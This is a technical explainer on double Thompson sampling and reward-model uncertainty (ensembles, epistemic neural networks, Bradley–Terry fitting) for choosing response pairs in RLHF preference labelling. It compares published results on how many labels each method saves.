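# Double Thompson sampling for choosing which language-model responses to compare

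## The problem of choosing which two responses to compare

Double Thompson sampling is a rule for choosing which two language-model responses a rater should compare. Developers tune language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly on such comparisons. A rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the developers adjust the model to write more of what raters pick. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and each recorded choice is called a label. Collecting labels takes time or money, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists the search for informative questions among the main difficulties of RLHF.

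The evidence that double Thompson sampling helps is mixed. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, found it the best of the four selection rules they compared at Google DeepMind. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, found that it did worse than picking pairs at random. To understand why these results conflict, readers need to know how the labels are collected and how researchers judge whether a rule reduces the number of labels needed.

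### The query loop

Developers collect preference labels in a loop. For each prompt, the language model writes N responses, called the candidate set, and a selection rule chooses two of them. A rater reads both and picks one, which gives a single label. The developers then refit a reward model, a network that scores each prompt-response pair, and the selection rule can use the new scores on the next prompts.

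The rule chooses from many pairs. Dwaracherla and colleagues generated 100 candidates per prompt, which makes 4,950 possible pairs, and sent one pair to the rater. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same company, used 16 candidates, or 120 pairs. Melikidze and colleagues took one response from each of 30 language models, or 435 pairs. In practice the loop handles prompts in batches (32 at a time in Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiment, 64 in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*), so the reward model lags a little behind the labels.

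All three studies used a simulated rater, either a large reward model or a language model, instead of people to supply the labels. Dwaracherla and colleagues built theirs on Gemini Pro and fitted it to human preference data from the AI company Anthropic, while the reward models they tested used the much smaller Gemini Nano. They wanted the rater to behave in ways too complex for the learning model to copy exactly, because human raters probably do too. Simulation makes experiments easy to repeat, but the results apply to human raters only to the extent that the simulator resembles them.

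### From labels to scores

A label records which response won and leaves out by how much. To turn labels into scores, all of these experiments rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that ties the probability of a choice to the difference between two rewards:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ and $y'$ are the two responses, and $r$ is the reward. If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-reward response has a 73% chance if the gap is 1, 88% if it is 2, and 95% if it is 3. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change it. Preference labels therefore can't determine the absolute level of the rewards.

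Fitting the reward model means finding the network weights under which the recorded labels are most probable. The penalty for each label is $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the model estimates the gap between the two responses' scores at 1, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater picks the higher-scoring response and 1.31 when the rater picks the other. The label moves the estimated gap in proportion to $1 - P$, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. A label that confirms a choice the model was already nearly certain of therefore hardly changes the model, and the money spent on it is mostly wasted.

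### Which uncertainty a label can reduce

The pair whose outcome is hardest to predict is not necessarily the best one to compare, because a choice can be hard to predict for two reasons. Raters may disagree, either because the two responses are about equally good or because people's tastes differ. Kaufmann and colleagues use the standard term aleatoric uncertainty for this kind, and no number of further labels removes it. The reward model may also not yet have been trained on enough labels to predict which response is better. This kind is called epistemic uncertainty, and it shrinks as labels come in.

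Two pairs can have equally unpredictable labels even though only one of those labels would help identify the reward function. Suppose the labels so far leave two reward functions equally plausible. For pair A, both functions give the first response a 50% chance of winning. For pair B, one function gives it 95% and the other gives it 5%. Averaged over the two functions, the first response has a 50% chance of winning in either pair. But a label on pair A leaves the two functions equally plausible, while a label on pair B moves the odds between them from even to 19 to 1.

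Some selection rules favor the less useful comparison. Kaufmann and colleagues warn against choosing queries by the average entropy of the predictions, where entropy measures how close a prediction is to a coin toss. In the example, the average entropy is one bit for pair A and about 0.29 bits for pair B, so this rule would choose pair A, whose label is useless. The variance of the prediction across the two reward functions is zero for pair A and about 0.2 for pair B, so choosing by variance would correctly select pair B.

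Raters often disagree in these experiments. When Dwaracherla and colleagues had their simulated rater label the same pair twice, the two labels matched about 62% of the time on average, which is the rate expected for a pair on which raters split roughly 75 to 25. They attribute most of the inconsistency to differences between raters, reasoning that one person would seldom reverse a choice, and they treat the simulator as a pool of people. Even a reward model that matched the pool's preferences exactly would mispredict about a quarter of the labels on a pair with that split.

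Asghari and colleagues give an example in which a prompt asked whether the sentiment of a comment about water intake was positive or negative. Among sixteen responses, the pair whose predicted preference varied least across plausible reward functions was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The pair whose predicted preference varied most was "positive" and "Neutral". A rater's choice between the first two would show at most which phrasing the rater prefers, while a choice between the second two would help show which answer is right. The example uses the reward model's initial weights, before training on any labels, so it illustrates the idea but provides little evidence about how reliable the uncertainty estimates are later.

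A reward model with a single set of scores gives only one score gap per pair, so it cannot distinguish pair A from pair B. Distinguishing them requires a collection of reward functions that all fit the data, which researchers obtain from an ensemble of networks or an epistemic neural network (ENN).

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling is a simple way to use such a collection. It was proposed in 1933 for clinical trials with two treatments. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) explains the method using counts like 600 successes in 1,000 tries for option A and 2 successes in 5 tries for option B.

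A greedy rule compares the averages, 60% against 40%, and picks A. It then keeps picking A almost indefinitely, because a few more tries hardly change an average over a thousand, and B never gets the tries that might show it to be better. Thompson sampling randomly draws one plausible success rate for each option and picks the option with the higher draw. A's draws all land close to 60%. B has only five tries, so its draws can land almost anywhere between 10% and 80%. About 18% of them are higher than A's, so the method picks B about 18% of the time. This is also the probability, given the data so far, that B is the better option.

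B's share of the picks changes with its results, and five more failures in a row would cut it from 18% to under 1%. A third option with 400 successes in 1,000 tries would have the same 40% average as B, but it would get almost no picks from the start, because after that many tries there is practically no chance that it beats A. Rules that explore by occasionally picking an option at random would keep trying it.

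With language models, the options are responses, and keeping a tally for each one is impractical because a model rarely writes the same long response twice. Thompson sampling therefore draws a whole reward function from the current beliefs, scores all N candidates with it, and chooses the response with the highest score. Because a reward function covers every response, a label on one response also shifts the beliefs about similar responses.

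Each draw in Thompson sampling yields one response, but a comparison needs two, so double Thompson sampling uses a second draw to choose the other response. Theorists call such problems contextual dueling bandits. "Bandit" comes from the slot machine, "dueling" refers to feedback that is the result of a contest between two options, and "contextual" means that the best option depends on the prompt.

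### Regret, and two reasons to collect labels

Bandit theory scores a selection rule by its regret. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, write the regret of a pair as the reward of the best response minus the average reward of the two responses shown:

$$R = r(x, y^*) - \frac{r(x,y) + r(x,y')}{2}$$

Suppose the best response to a prompt has a reward of 3. Comparing it with a response whose reward is 2.8 gives a regret of 0.1, while comparing it with one whose reward is 0 gives a regret of 1.5. Regret is zero only when both responses are as good as the best one, but raters then split evenly between them, so their labels don't distinguish the two.

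Whether regret matters depends on who compares the responses. Liu and colleagues distinguish between labels from users and labels from paid raters. A company may collect labels from its users while it serves them, as when ChatGPT shows two responses and invites the user to pick one. Those users came for a good answer, so every weak response serves them badly, and the natural aim is to keep total regret over all prompts low. If the company pays raters instead, poor responses harm no one, and the aim is to learn as much as possible from each label, regardless of the quality of the responses.

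Liu and colleagues object that double Thompson sampling belongs to the first situation, while Dwaracherla and colleagues tested it by a standard that belongs to the second. The objection is fair, but it does not show that the rule must do badly with paid raters. The rule compares two responses that each have some chance of being the best, and a developer who wants to find the best response most needs to tell those two apart. Dwaracherla and colleagues make this case, arguing that a rule that seeks information of any kind can use labels to score a response more exactly when earlier labels have already shown it to be poor. Experiments are needed to show which consideration matters more.

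### How experiments measure a saving

The usual baseline is passive sampling, which draws two responses from the language model and sends them to the rater without using a reward model. Dwaracherla and colleagues describe this as standard practice in RLHF. It takes less compute because the model writes two responses instead of a hundred. It is also a stronger baseline than it sounds, because two random responses can differ in any of the ways the model's responses vary. Melikidze and colleagues use a random pair from the candidate set as the baseline in their experiments. Thirty models of very different sizes wrote those candidates, so a random pair can easily match a strong response with a weak one.

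The DeepMind experiments and that of Liu and colleagues report performance as a win rate, which is how often the rater prefers the tuned system's response to a baseline response on fresh prompts, with 50% being a tie. Dwaracherla and colleagues averaged the simulated rater's preference over 2,048 prompts, using Gemini Nano's ordinary responses as the baseline. Asghari and colleagues averaged it over 1,000 prompts, and their baseline was a Gemma model, one of Google's open models, before any RLHF. In both cases the simulated rater that supplied the labels also judged the result. A high win rate thus means that the system learned that rater's preferences, and win rates from experiments with different raters and baselines are not comparable. Melikidze and colleagues report scores on standard benchmarks instead.

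The labels also have to change what the system writes. In the simplest method, best-of-N selection, the language model writes N responses, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. The language model does not change, so the result can never be better than the best of its N responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) changes the language model's weights to fit the labels, without a separate reward model. For each label, it raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model.

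Researchers then plot performance against the number of labels, with one curve for each method. They calculate the label saving at a chosen level of performance by dividing the number of labels the baseline takes to reach it by the number the method takes. Asghari and colleagues used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the performance their baseline reached with 200,000, a more than tenfold saving. Dwaracherla and colleagues report a saving of about tenfold at the level passive sampling reached with 30,000 labels. Liu and colleagues report twofold to fivefold savings.

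These ratios need careful interpretation because learning curves flatten. Where the baseline's curve is almost flat, a lead of a point or two in win rate can mean that the baseline needs ten times as many labels to catch up. Above the win rate where the baseline stops improving, the ratio is undefined. Asghari and colleagues also give a figure of 1,000, but it comes from extending two fitted curves, one to a million labels and the other to a billion, and nobody has collected a billion labels to test it.

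A saving does not always come from the choice of pairs, either. The method behind the more-than-tenfold figure also retrains the language model while the labels come in, whereas its baseline waits until the end, so the two curves differ in at least two respects. Melikidze and colleagues kept the prompts the same across their curves and varied only the rule that picked the pair, which makes it possible to tell whether the rule itself helps or hurts.

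## Representing reward uncertainty with ensembles and epistemic neural networks

In Bayesian statistics, the plausible reward functions that a selection rule draws on come from the posterior, a probability distribution over the reward model's weights $\theta$ given the labels $D$:

$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(\theta)\prod_i P(c_i \mid \theta)}{\int p(\theta')\prod_i P(c_i \mid \theta')\,d\theta'}$$

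Here $p(\theta)$ is the prior, which describes how plausible each set of weights was before any labels came in, and $c_i$ is the $i$-th recorded choice. The numerator is easy to compute for any one set of weights, but the denominator adds up the same quantity over all possible sets, and no formula gives that total for a neural network. Brute force is impractical too, because trying just two values per weight in a network with 300 weights would take more than $10^{90}$ evaluations, and the Gemma model that Asghari and colleagues used has about nine billion weights.

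*Ensemble Sampling* (Lu and Van Roy, 2017) reviews the standard ways around the problem. If the reward is a linear function of known features and the noise is Gaussian, the posterior is also Gaussian, and it can be computed exactly by updating its mean and covariance after each observation. For other models, the Laplace approximation puts a Gaussian around the best-fitting weights. It works only if the posterior has a single peak, and its covariance matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, so the matrix grows with the square of the number of weights. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods take many small random steps through the space of weights, which is too slow for large networks. Researchers can still use the Laplace approximation on a small part of a model. *RewardUQ* (Yang, Stante and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, lists several projects that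 apply it only to the last layer or to a small add-on.

### Ensemble sampling

Lu and Van Roy's method replaces the posterior with M models, initially drawn from the prior. In each round, it picks one model at random instead of sampling from the posterior, takes the action that model scores highest, observes the outcome, and updates all M models.

For this to work, the members have to differ by the right amount. Lu and Van Roy therefore give each member its own starting point and its own noisy copy of the data. A case with one unknown number shows why this works. Suppose the prior for a reward has mean 0 and variance 1, and a single measurement with noise variance 1 comes out at 2. Bayes's rule gives a posterior with mean 1 and variance 1/2. In the ensemble, member $m$ draws a starting value $\theta_m$ from the prior, adds noise $w_m$ of variance 1 to the measurement, and finds the value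 $\nu$ that minimizes

$$(2 + w_m - \nu)^2 + (\nu - \theta_m)^2$$

Each member's solution is $(2 + w_m + \theta_m)/2$, halfway between its noisy measurement and its starting value. Across members, the solutions have mean 1 and variance $(1+1)/4 = 1/2$, the same as the posterior.

Without the added noise, the members' variance would be 1/4 instead of 1/2, and the proportional shortfall would grow with more data. After 99 measurements, the posterior's standard deviation is 0.1, but the members' values would have a standard deviation of only 0.01. The ensemble losses given by Dwaracherla and colleagues and by Melikidze and colleagues add no noise to the labels, so by this reasoning their members' scores would end up too close together once there are many labels. However, a neural network has far more freedom than a single number, so the example suggests the direction of the error but gives little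 indication of its size.

Lu and Van Roy prove that the match with the posterior is exact for linear rewards with Gaussian noise, provided the sequence of actions is fixed in advance. In practice the ensemble's own draws decide which actions produce data, and this can skew the members. For that case they prove a bound. The extra regret per round, compared with exact Thompson sampling, is at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the gap between the best and worst action if

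$$M \ge \frac{4|\mathcal{A}|}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{4|\mathcal{A}|T}{\epsilon^3}$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $T$ the number of rounds. The encouraging part is that M grows only with the logarithm of $T$. The constants are less encouraging. For 100 actions, 30,000 rounds and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the bound asks for about 930,000 members, while Dwaracherla and colleagues used ten. The condition is sufficient, not necessary, and Lu and Van Roy call the result a sanity check. Their own simulations with neural networks needed only a few models. *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling* (Qin and colleagues, 2022) contains a later regret bound, again for linear rewards, and leaves neural networks to future research. The case for ensembles of reward models therefore rests on experiments.

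A small ensemble also approximates the posterior only coarsely. If a response has a 5% chance of being the best, there is a 60% chance that none of ten independently drawn members ranks it first. In that case, drawing a member at random and taking its top-ranked response cannot select that response until training changes the members' scores.

### Heads on a shared embedding

Running ten separate language models would take about ten times as much compute as running one. Reward-model ensembles avoid most of this extra compute by sharing nearly all of the network. A pretrained language model, the backbone, takes the prompt and the response and outputs an embedding, a long list of numbers that summarizes them. Each of S small networks, called heads, then turns the embedding into a score. The backbone runs once per response however many heads there are. Dwaracherla and colleagues used heads with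 two hidden layers of 128 units each.

For a Thompson draw, the program picks a number from 1 to S at random and uses that head as the reward function.

### Epistemic neural networks

An epistemic neural network generalizes this setup. It takes an extra input $z$, the epistemic index, and comes with a reference distribution $p_z$ from which to draw it. For a reward model, the output is

$$r_\theta(x, y \mid z), \qquad z \sim p_z$$

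Fixing $z$ gives an ordinary reward function that scores any response $y$ to any prompt $x$, and changing $z$ gives a different one. If a response's score varies a lot with $z$, the labels collected so far leave that score uncertain.

An ensemble is an epistemic neural network (ENN) in which $z$ is the member's number. The reference distribution is uniform on $\{1, \dots, S\}$, and $r_\theta(x, y \mid z) = r_{\theta_z}(x, y)$, where $\theta_z$ are the weights of head $z$. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2023) write ensembles this way in *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks*, following a 2021 paper that introduced ENNs. Bayesian neural networks, which keep an explicit distribution over weights, are also ENNs, but an ENN doesn't have to follow Bayes's rule. Researchers judge ENNs by their predictions.

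The definition of an epistemic neural network (ENN) also allows designs that need less computation than an ensemble. Osband, Wen and colleagues describe the epinet, a small network whose output is added to that of an ordinary network. The epinet takes as input features from the ordinary network and a $z$ made of several normally distributed random numbers (eight in their tests). Because $z$ varies continuously, one set of weights gives an unlimited number of functions. On synthetic problems, the epinet matched large ensembles with a small fraction of the computation. Dwaracherla and colleagues nevertheless used a plain ensemble and left other ENN designs for later work.

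### What keeps the members apart

All ensemble members learn from the same labels, so they need another source of variety to keep them from becoming copies of one another. The simplest is to give each one different random starting weights. Two heads initialized this way give different scores, and training brings their predictions together only where there are labels to fit.

The usual way to prevent overfitting is a penalty that pulls all weights toward zero. Dwaracherla and colleagues use one for their single-head model, but in an ensemble it would make the heads agree even where no labels inform them. Suppose each head computes the reward as $w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2$, where $f_1$ measures whether the response answers the question and $f_2$ whether it cites sources. If every labeled pair so far differs only in $f_1$, no label affects $w_2$, and the penalty shrinks it to zero in every head. Every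 head then gives the same score to two responses that answer the question equally well, even if only one cites sources, so the ensemble shows no uncertainty about the value of sources despite having no data on it.

An anchor fixes this by pulling each head back to its own starting weights instead. In the example, every head keeps its own random $w_2$, so some heads score the response with sources higher and others score it lower. This disagreement correctly represents the uncertainty about $w_2$. Once labels provide information about $w_2$, they outweigh the anchor and the heads' values converge.

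Melikidze and colleagues train their heads with a loss that has three terms:

$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{k=1}^{S}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln\sigma(r_k(x,y^+) - r_k(x,y^-))\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r_k(x,y^+) + r_k(x,y^-))^2\big] + \zeta\,\lVert\theta_k - \tilde\theta_k\rVert^2\Big)$$

Here $y^+$ is the response the rater picked, $y^-$ is the other one, $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the training labels. The $-\ln\sigma$ term is the Bradley–Terry penalty, which is larger when the predicted probability of the rater's choice is lower. The term with $\zeta$ is the anchor, which grows with the squared distance between head $k$'s weights $\theta_k$ and its random starting weights $\tilde\theta_k$. The term with $\gamma$ is a centering penalty, which deals with a side effect of the Bradley–Terry model. Dwaracherla and colleagues use a similar loss without the centering penalty.

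The anchor has to weaken over time because Bayes's rule counts the prior only once, so its share of the total shrinks as labels accumulate. Dwaracherla and colleagues accordingly reduce the anchor in inverse proportion to the number of labels. Melikidze and colleagues reduce it exponentially over the rounds of collection, reasoning that it matters most early, when training changes the weights quickly. An exponential decline eventually outpaces an inverse one, so late in collection their anchor does little to keep the heads from converging.

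How much the heads differ at the start also matters. Dwaracherla and colleagues multiplied the heads' outputs by 0.1, 1 or 10 and kept the scale that worked best for each selection rule. If a typical random score gap is 1 before scaling, a head initially predicts a 73% preference at a scale of 1. At a scale of 0.1 the prediction is 52%, so all heads start near 50%. At a scale of 10 it is over 99.9%, so the heads start with strong, conflicting predictions that the labels must correct.

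Fixed prior networks offer another way to keep members apart. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed building each member as the sum of a trainable network and a random network that never changes:

$$r_k(x,y) = f_k(x,y) + p_k(x,y)$$

Training adjusts only $f_k$, so that the sum of $f_k$ and the random $p_k$ fits the labels. This teaches $f_k to correct the errors of $p_k$ on responses similar to the labeled ones. No label forces that correction on unfamiliar responses, so the members' scores still differ randomly there. An anchor restricts the weights and needs a well-chosen strength, whereas a prior network acts directly on the scores and is not changed by training.

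Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer supported the idea with an analysis of linear models and some simple experiments. They left open which random functions make good priors and whether a single network could replace the ensemble. The epinet is one answer to the second question, and it contains a fixed prior network of its own. Asghari and colleagues used prior networks with language models on a larger scale, pairing 100 of them with 100 trainable networks. Their epistemic index runs from 0 to 100, where 0 selects a separate head that gives the best single estimate of the reward.

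### Why scores drift and how centering helps

Bradley–Terry labels depend only on the differences between scores, so adding a constant to all of a head's scores doesn't change how well it fits the labels. The constant can differ between heads, and also between prompts, because the two responses in a comparison always share a prompt.

Suppose one head scores three responses 2, 1 and 0, and another scores them 7, 6 and 5. The two heads make identical predictions, including an 88% chance that the best response beats the worst. Yet the standard deviation of each response's score across the heads is about 3.5, so a method that measures uncertainty one response at a time would rate all three scores as highly uncertain.

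Melikidze and colleagues measure the uncertainty in each response's score by the standard deviation across heads. They add a multiple of it to the average score to get an upper bound, and subtract the same amount to get a lower bound. They bound the probability that one response is preferred to another by comparing the first response's upper bound with the second's lower bound, and vice versa. With a multiple of one, the chance that the best response in the example beats the worst would range from 0.6% to 99.99%, even though both heads predict exactly 88%.

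The centering penalty removes the drift by penalizing the square of the sum of the two scores. If the scores are $m + g/2$ and $m - g/2$, where $m$ is the midpoint and $g$ is the gap, their sum is $2m$ and the penalty is $4m^2$. Because the penalty does not depend on the gap, it moves the midpoint toward zero without changing the prediction. In the example, both heads then give the best response a score of 1 and the worst a score of −1, and the false uncertainty disappears. However, the penalty also pulls a pair of excellent responses toward the same midpoint as a pair of poor ones, which is a reason to keep $\gamma$ small.

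Some methods, including those used in the DeepMind experiments, don't need centering. If a program draws one head and picks its highest-scoring response, adding a constant to all of that head's scores doesn't change the pick. The constant also has no effect if the program computes a preference probability within each head and then takes the variance of those probabilities across heads.

### Testing uncertainty with joint predictions

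To judge whether an ensemble's uncertainty is any good, researchers have to look at more than one comparison at a time. A prediction about a single comparison is a marginal prediction. A joint prediction gives a probability to every combination of outcomes for several comparisons. An ENN computes it by multiplying the probabilities for each value of $z$ and only then averaging over $z$:

$$P(c_1, \dots, c_\tau) = \int p_z(dz) \prod_{t=1}^{\tau} P(c_t \mid z)$$

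The joint log-loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the combination that actually occurred. Lower is better.

Suppose two prompts each have one response with bullet points and one in plain prose, and nobody knows yet which style raters prefer. A single reward function gives each style a 50% chance of being preferred in both comparisons. In a two-member ensemble, one member gives bullet points a 95% chance in both, and the other gives them 5%.

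| Outcome of the two comparisons | Single reward function | Two-member ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Bullet points win both | 25% | 45.25% |
| Prose wins both | 25% | 45.25% |
| Bullet points win only on the first prompt | 25% | 4.75% |
| Bullet points win only on the second prompt | 25% | 4.75% |

On either comparison alone, both models predict 50% and have a log-loss of 0.69. If raters favor one style 95% of the time, the average joint log-loss is 1.39 for the single reward function and 1.01 for the ensemble. If the two outcomes were unrelated, joint log-loss would penalize the ensemble for linking them. Its average would be 1.92, worse than the single reward function's 1.39.

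The joint prediction also determines how much a model can learn from a label. If bullet points win the first comparison, the ensemble's prediction for the second rises from 50% to 90.5%, while the single reward function's prediction stays at 50%. Osband, Wen and colleagues give an example in which choosing well depends on joint predictions. All but one of the actions succeed half the time. The remaining action either always succeeds or always fails, with equal probability. Every action has a 50% chance of succeeding on the next try, so marginal predictions can't show which one is worth testing. Joint predictions about two tries can show this, because the special action must either succeed twice or fail twice. With marginal predictions alone, the expected regret grows with the number of actions, while with exact Thompson sampling it stays bounded.

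Two comparisons picked at random are usually almost unrelated, so testing joint predictions on them would reveal little. Dwaracherla and colleagues instead use dyadic joint log-loss, from a 2022 paper by Osband and colleagues. To compute it, they pick two comparisons at random, build a longer list by drawing repeatedly from those two, and take the joint log-loss of the labels for the whole list. Because the same comparisons recur, earlier labels help predict later ones, and a model does well only if its predictions reflect that. Dwaracherla and colleagues' ensemble did much better on this measure than a single head with similar marginal loss.

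### What a frozen backbone leaves out

Most of these ensembles freeze the backbone, so labels change the heads but not the embedding. This saves a lot of computation, but it means the ensemble represents uncertainty only in the heads. Suppose the backbone produces nearly the same embedding for a correct proof and for one with a subtle mistake. Every head then gives the two proofs nearly equal scores, so every member predicts a preference of about 50%, and the variance across members is close to zero. The ensemble can't distinguish this pair from two equally good responses. Labeling the pair wouldn't help much either, because the embeddings contain almost no information from which the heads could learn the difference.

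Dwaracherla and colleagues expect that tuning the backbone too would improve performance, but they leave open how to explore while doing so. Asghari and colleagues update the backbone together with the head for the single best estimate, then freeze the backbone while they update the rest of the ensemble. The embedding can therefore improve as labels come in, but all ensemble members still share it. Asghari and colleagues list modeling uncertainty deeper in the network as future work.

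Yang and colleagues describe alternatives in which the ensemble members differ in more than their heads. Researchers have trained several complete reward models from different random seeds, or given each member its own low-rank adapters (LoRA), small trainable matrices added to the layers of a shared model. Both approaches use more computing resources than separate heads. Yang and colleagues also found that the backbone's size and initialization affected the results most, which is consistent with the heads being limited by the embedding they receive.

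### An ensemble of policies

Menet, Krause and Rahimi (2026), in *POETS*, do without a reward model altogether and keep an ensemble of language models, or policies. They rely on the mathematical fact behind direct preference optimization. Suppose training maximizes the reward minus $\beta$ times a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy $\pi$ then implies the reward it was trained on:

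$$r_\pi(x,y) = \beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \ln Z(x)\right)$$

If $\beta$ is 1, and a policy makes one response twice as likely as the reference model does and another half as likely, the implied rewards differ by $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. Computing $\ln Z(x)$ would require an infeasible sum over all possible responses, but the term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. This is the same free constant that causes drift in reward-model ensembles.

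POETS trains each policy so that its implied rewards match the observed ones, with both measured relative to a batch average. To make the policies differ, it weights every response separately for each policy, drawing the weight from a Poisson distribution with mean 1. Each policy's training therefore omits about 37% of the responses and counts some others two or more times. Lu and Van Roy's added noise similarly varies the data between ensemble members. For a Thompson draw, POETS picks a policy at random and generates the response from it, whereas a draw from a reward-model ensemble can only choose among responses that have already been written.

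Sixteen full language models would take a lot of compute and memory, so the policies in POETS share one trainable backbone and differ only in LoRA adapters on the output layer. In a test with an eight-billion-parameter model, Menet and colleagues found that the ensemble took 7.7% longer to run and used 16.8% more memory than a single policy. They acknowledge that sharing so much may worsen the approximation to the posterior, and that the adapters' learning rate needs tuning to produce enough variety. Their regret guarantee applies to an exact form of Thompson sampling, not to POETS itself.

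POETS also differs in learning from a numerical reward for each response, such as the share of software tests a program passes, rather than from choices between two responses. Menet and colleagues report better results than with a single policy on tasks including protein design, mathematics and programming, but their experiments do not show how well a policy ensemble would select pairs for a rater.

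## How double Thompson sampling picks a pair

Wu and Liu (2016) designed double Thompson sampling, in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, for repeatedly comparing a fixed list of K options, such as rival ranking formulas for a search engine. Dwaracherla and colleagues later applied it to language models. They kept the idea of two independent draws but changed almost everything else, so the original proofs don't carry over.

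### The original algorithm for a fixed list

Wu and Liu's algorithm counts each option's wins against every other option. If option X has beaten option Y in six of eight comparisons, the belief about X's true win rate against Y is a Beta(7, 3) distribution, whose parameters are X's wins and losses, each plus one. Its mean is 70%, but about 9% of draws from it fall below 50%, and such a draw puts Y ahead for that round.

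To choose the first option, the algorithm draws a win rate for every pair and picks the option that beats the most opponents in that draw. To choose the second, it draws a new win rate for each of the other options against the first and picks the option with the highest one. The first option is also a candidate, with its win rate against itself set at 50%, so the algorithm compares it with itself if all the other draws fall below 50%.

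Comparing an option with itself provides no information, but Wu and Liu allow it to keep regret low. Once the algorithm has found the best option, showing it on both sides is the only choice that adds no regret. A poor option is unlikely to stay paired with itself for long, because the algorithm will soon sample a win rate above 50% for any option that beats it.

The algorithm also uses confidence bounds to rule options out. The bounds are the observed win rate plus or minus $\sqrt{\alpha \ln t / n}$, where $t$ is the round, $n$ is the number of times the pair has met, and $\alpha$ is a constant (0.51 in the experiments). In round 1,000, a pair that has met 200 times has a margin of 13 percentage points. An option can be chosen first only if it would beat at least as many opponents as any other option if every win rate equaled its upper bound. An option can't be the opponent if its lower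 bound against the first option is above 50%, because it would almost certainly win and the result would add little information.

Wu and Liu give an example of what could go wrong without the upper bounds. Option 1 is the best because it beats every other option 50.1% of the time. Option 2 always beats every option except option 1. In a typical draw, option 1 loses about half its contests and option 2 wins nearly all of its own, so the algorithm could keep choosing option 2 for a long time.

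Regret in this setting depends on how many other options each chosen option beats, rather than on a reward. Wu and Liu prove that, with K options and no exactly even pair, total regret after T rounds is at most of order $K^2 \log T$. Going from a thousand rounds to a million only doubles the logarithm. If one option beats all the others and a further assumption excludes certain ties, the bound improves to order $K \log T + K^2 \log\log T$.

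These bounds describe how regret grows over long runs, and they can be large. For a pair that splits 55 to 45, one term of the $K^2 \log T$ bound allows about 11,000 comparisons in a million rounds. The sharper bound also contains a term of order $K^3$, which does not grow with $T$ but is a million for 100 options. Wu and Liu say their bounds are probably loose, and their experiments support this. With five ranking formulas from a Microsoft search dataset, the algorithm had much lower regret than earlier methods when one formula beat all the others. It also performed well when feedback arrived late, which is encouraging for language models because their labels arrive in batches.

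### The version for language models

Tallies don't work for language-model responses, which rarely recur. For this reason Li, Zhao and Gu (2024), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits*, argue that nobody can adapt Wu and Liu's algorithm to changing contexts. Dwaracherla and colleagues get around the problem by replacing the tallies with an epistemic neural network. For each prompt $x$, their version works as follows:

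1. The language model writes N candidates, $y_1, \dots, y_N$.
2. The program draws an epistemic index $z$ and picks the candidate with the highest reward $r(x, y_n \mid z)$.
3. It draws a second index $z'$ independently and picks the candidate with the highest $r(x, y_n \mid z')$.
4. If both draws give the same candidate, it repeats step 3, up to 30 times in their experiments.
5. If the candidates still match, it picks the second one uniformly at random from the rest.

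The redraws take almost no compute. With 100 candidates and ten heads, the program computes 1,000 scores once, and each redraw then looks up another head's favorite. A program could also skip the redraws by counting how many heads favor each candidate and drawing the second response directly from those counts.

This version drops three parts of Wu and Liu's algorithm. One is the search for a strong challenger. Wu and Liu choose the second option by its sampled win rate against the first. Here, the second draw does not depend on the first response, except that the two must differ.

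The confidence bounds are gone too, which probably matters less. Wu and Liu found that their upper bounds seldom eliminated an option in practice. Their example of option 2 crowding out option 1 also can't occur with Bradley–Terry rewards. If option 1 has a slightly higher reward than option 2, and option 2 beats option 3 almost every time, then option 1 must also beat option 3 almost every time. Under any one reward function, the highest-scoring response is favored over every other response.

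The third change is that the algorithm can no longer compare a response with itself. This makes sense when a developer pays for each label, since comparing identical responses would waste money. But it also means that regret never disappears. If the best response to each prompt leads the second best by 0.5, every comparison of two different responses has a regret of at least 0.25, however accurate the reward model becomes. Total regret then grows in proportion to the number of prompts, so a bound of order $\log T$ or $\sqrt{T}$ can't hold for this version in general.

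### How often the rule chooses each pair

The chance that two responses are compared depends only on how often each one ranks first. Let $p_i$ be the share of draws in which response $i$ has the highest reward. *Duel-Evolve* (2026), a paper on choosing among a language model's answers, describes double Thompson sampling as picking two responses independently, with probability $p_i$ of picking response $i$ each time. Repeating the picks until the two responses differ changes the probability of each pair slightly.

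Response $i$ comes first with probability $p_i$. Given that, the redraws rule out $i$, so response $j$ comes second with probability $p_j/(1-p_i)$. The pair can also come up in the opposite order. Ignoring the random fallback, the total probability is

$$P(i \text{ meets } j) = p_i\,\frac{p_j}{1-p_i} + p_j\,\frac{p_i}{1-p_j} = p_i p_j\left[\frac{1}{1-p_i} + \frac{1}{1-p_j}\right]$$

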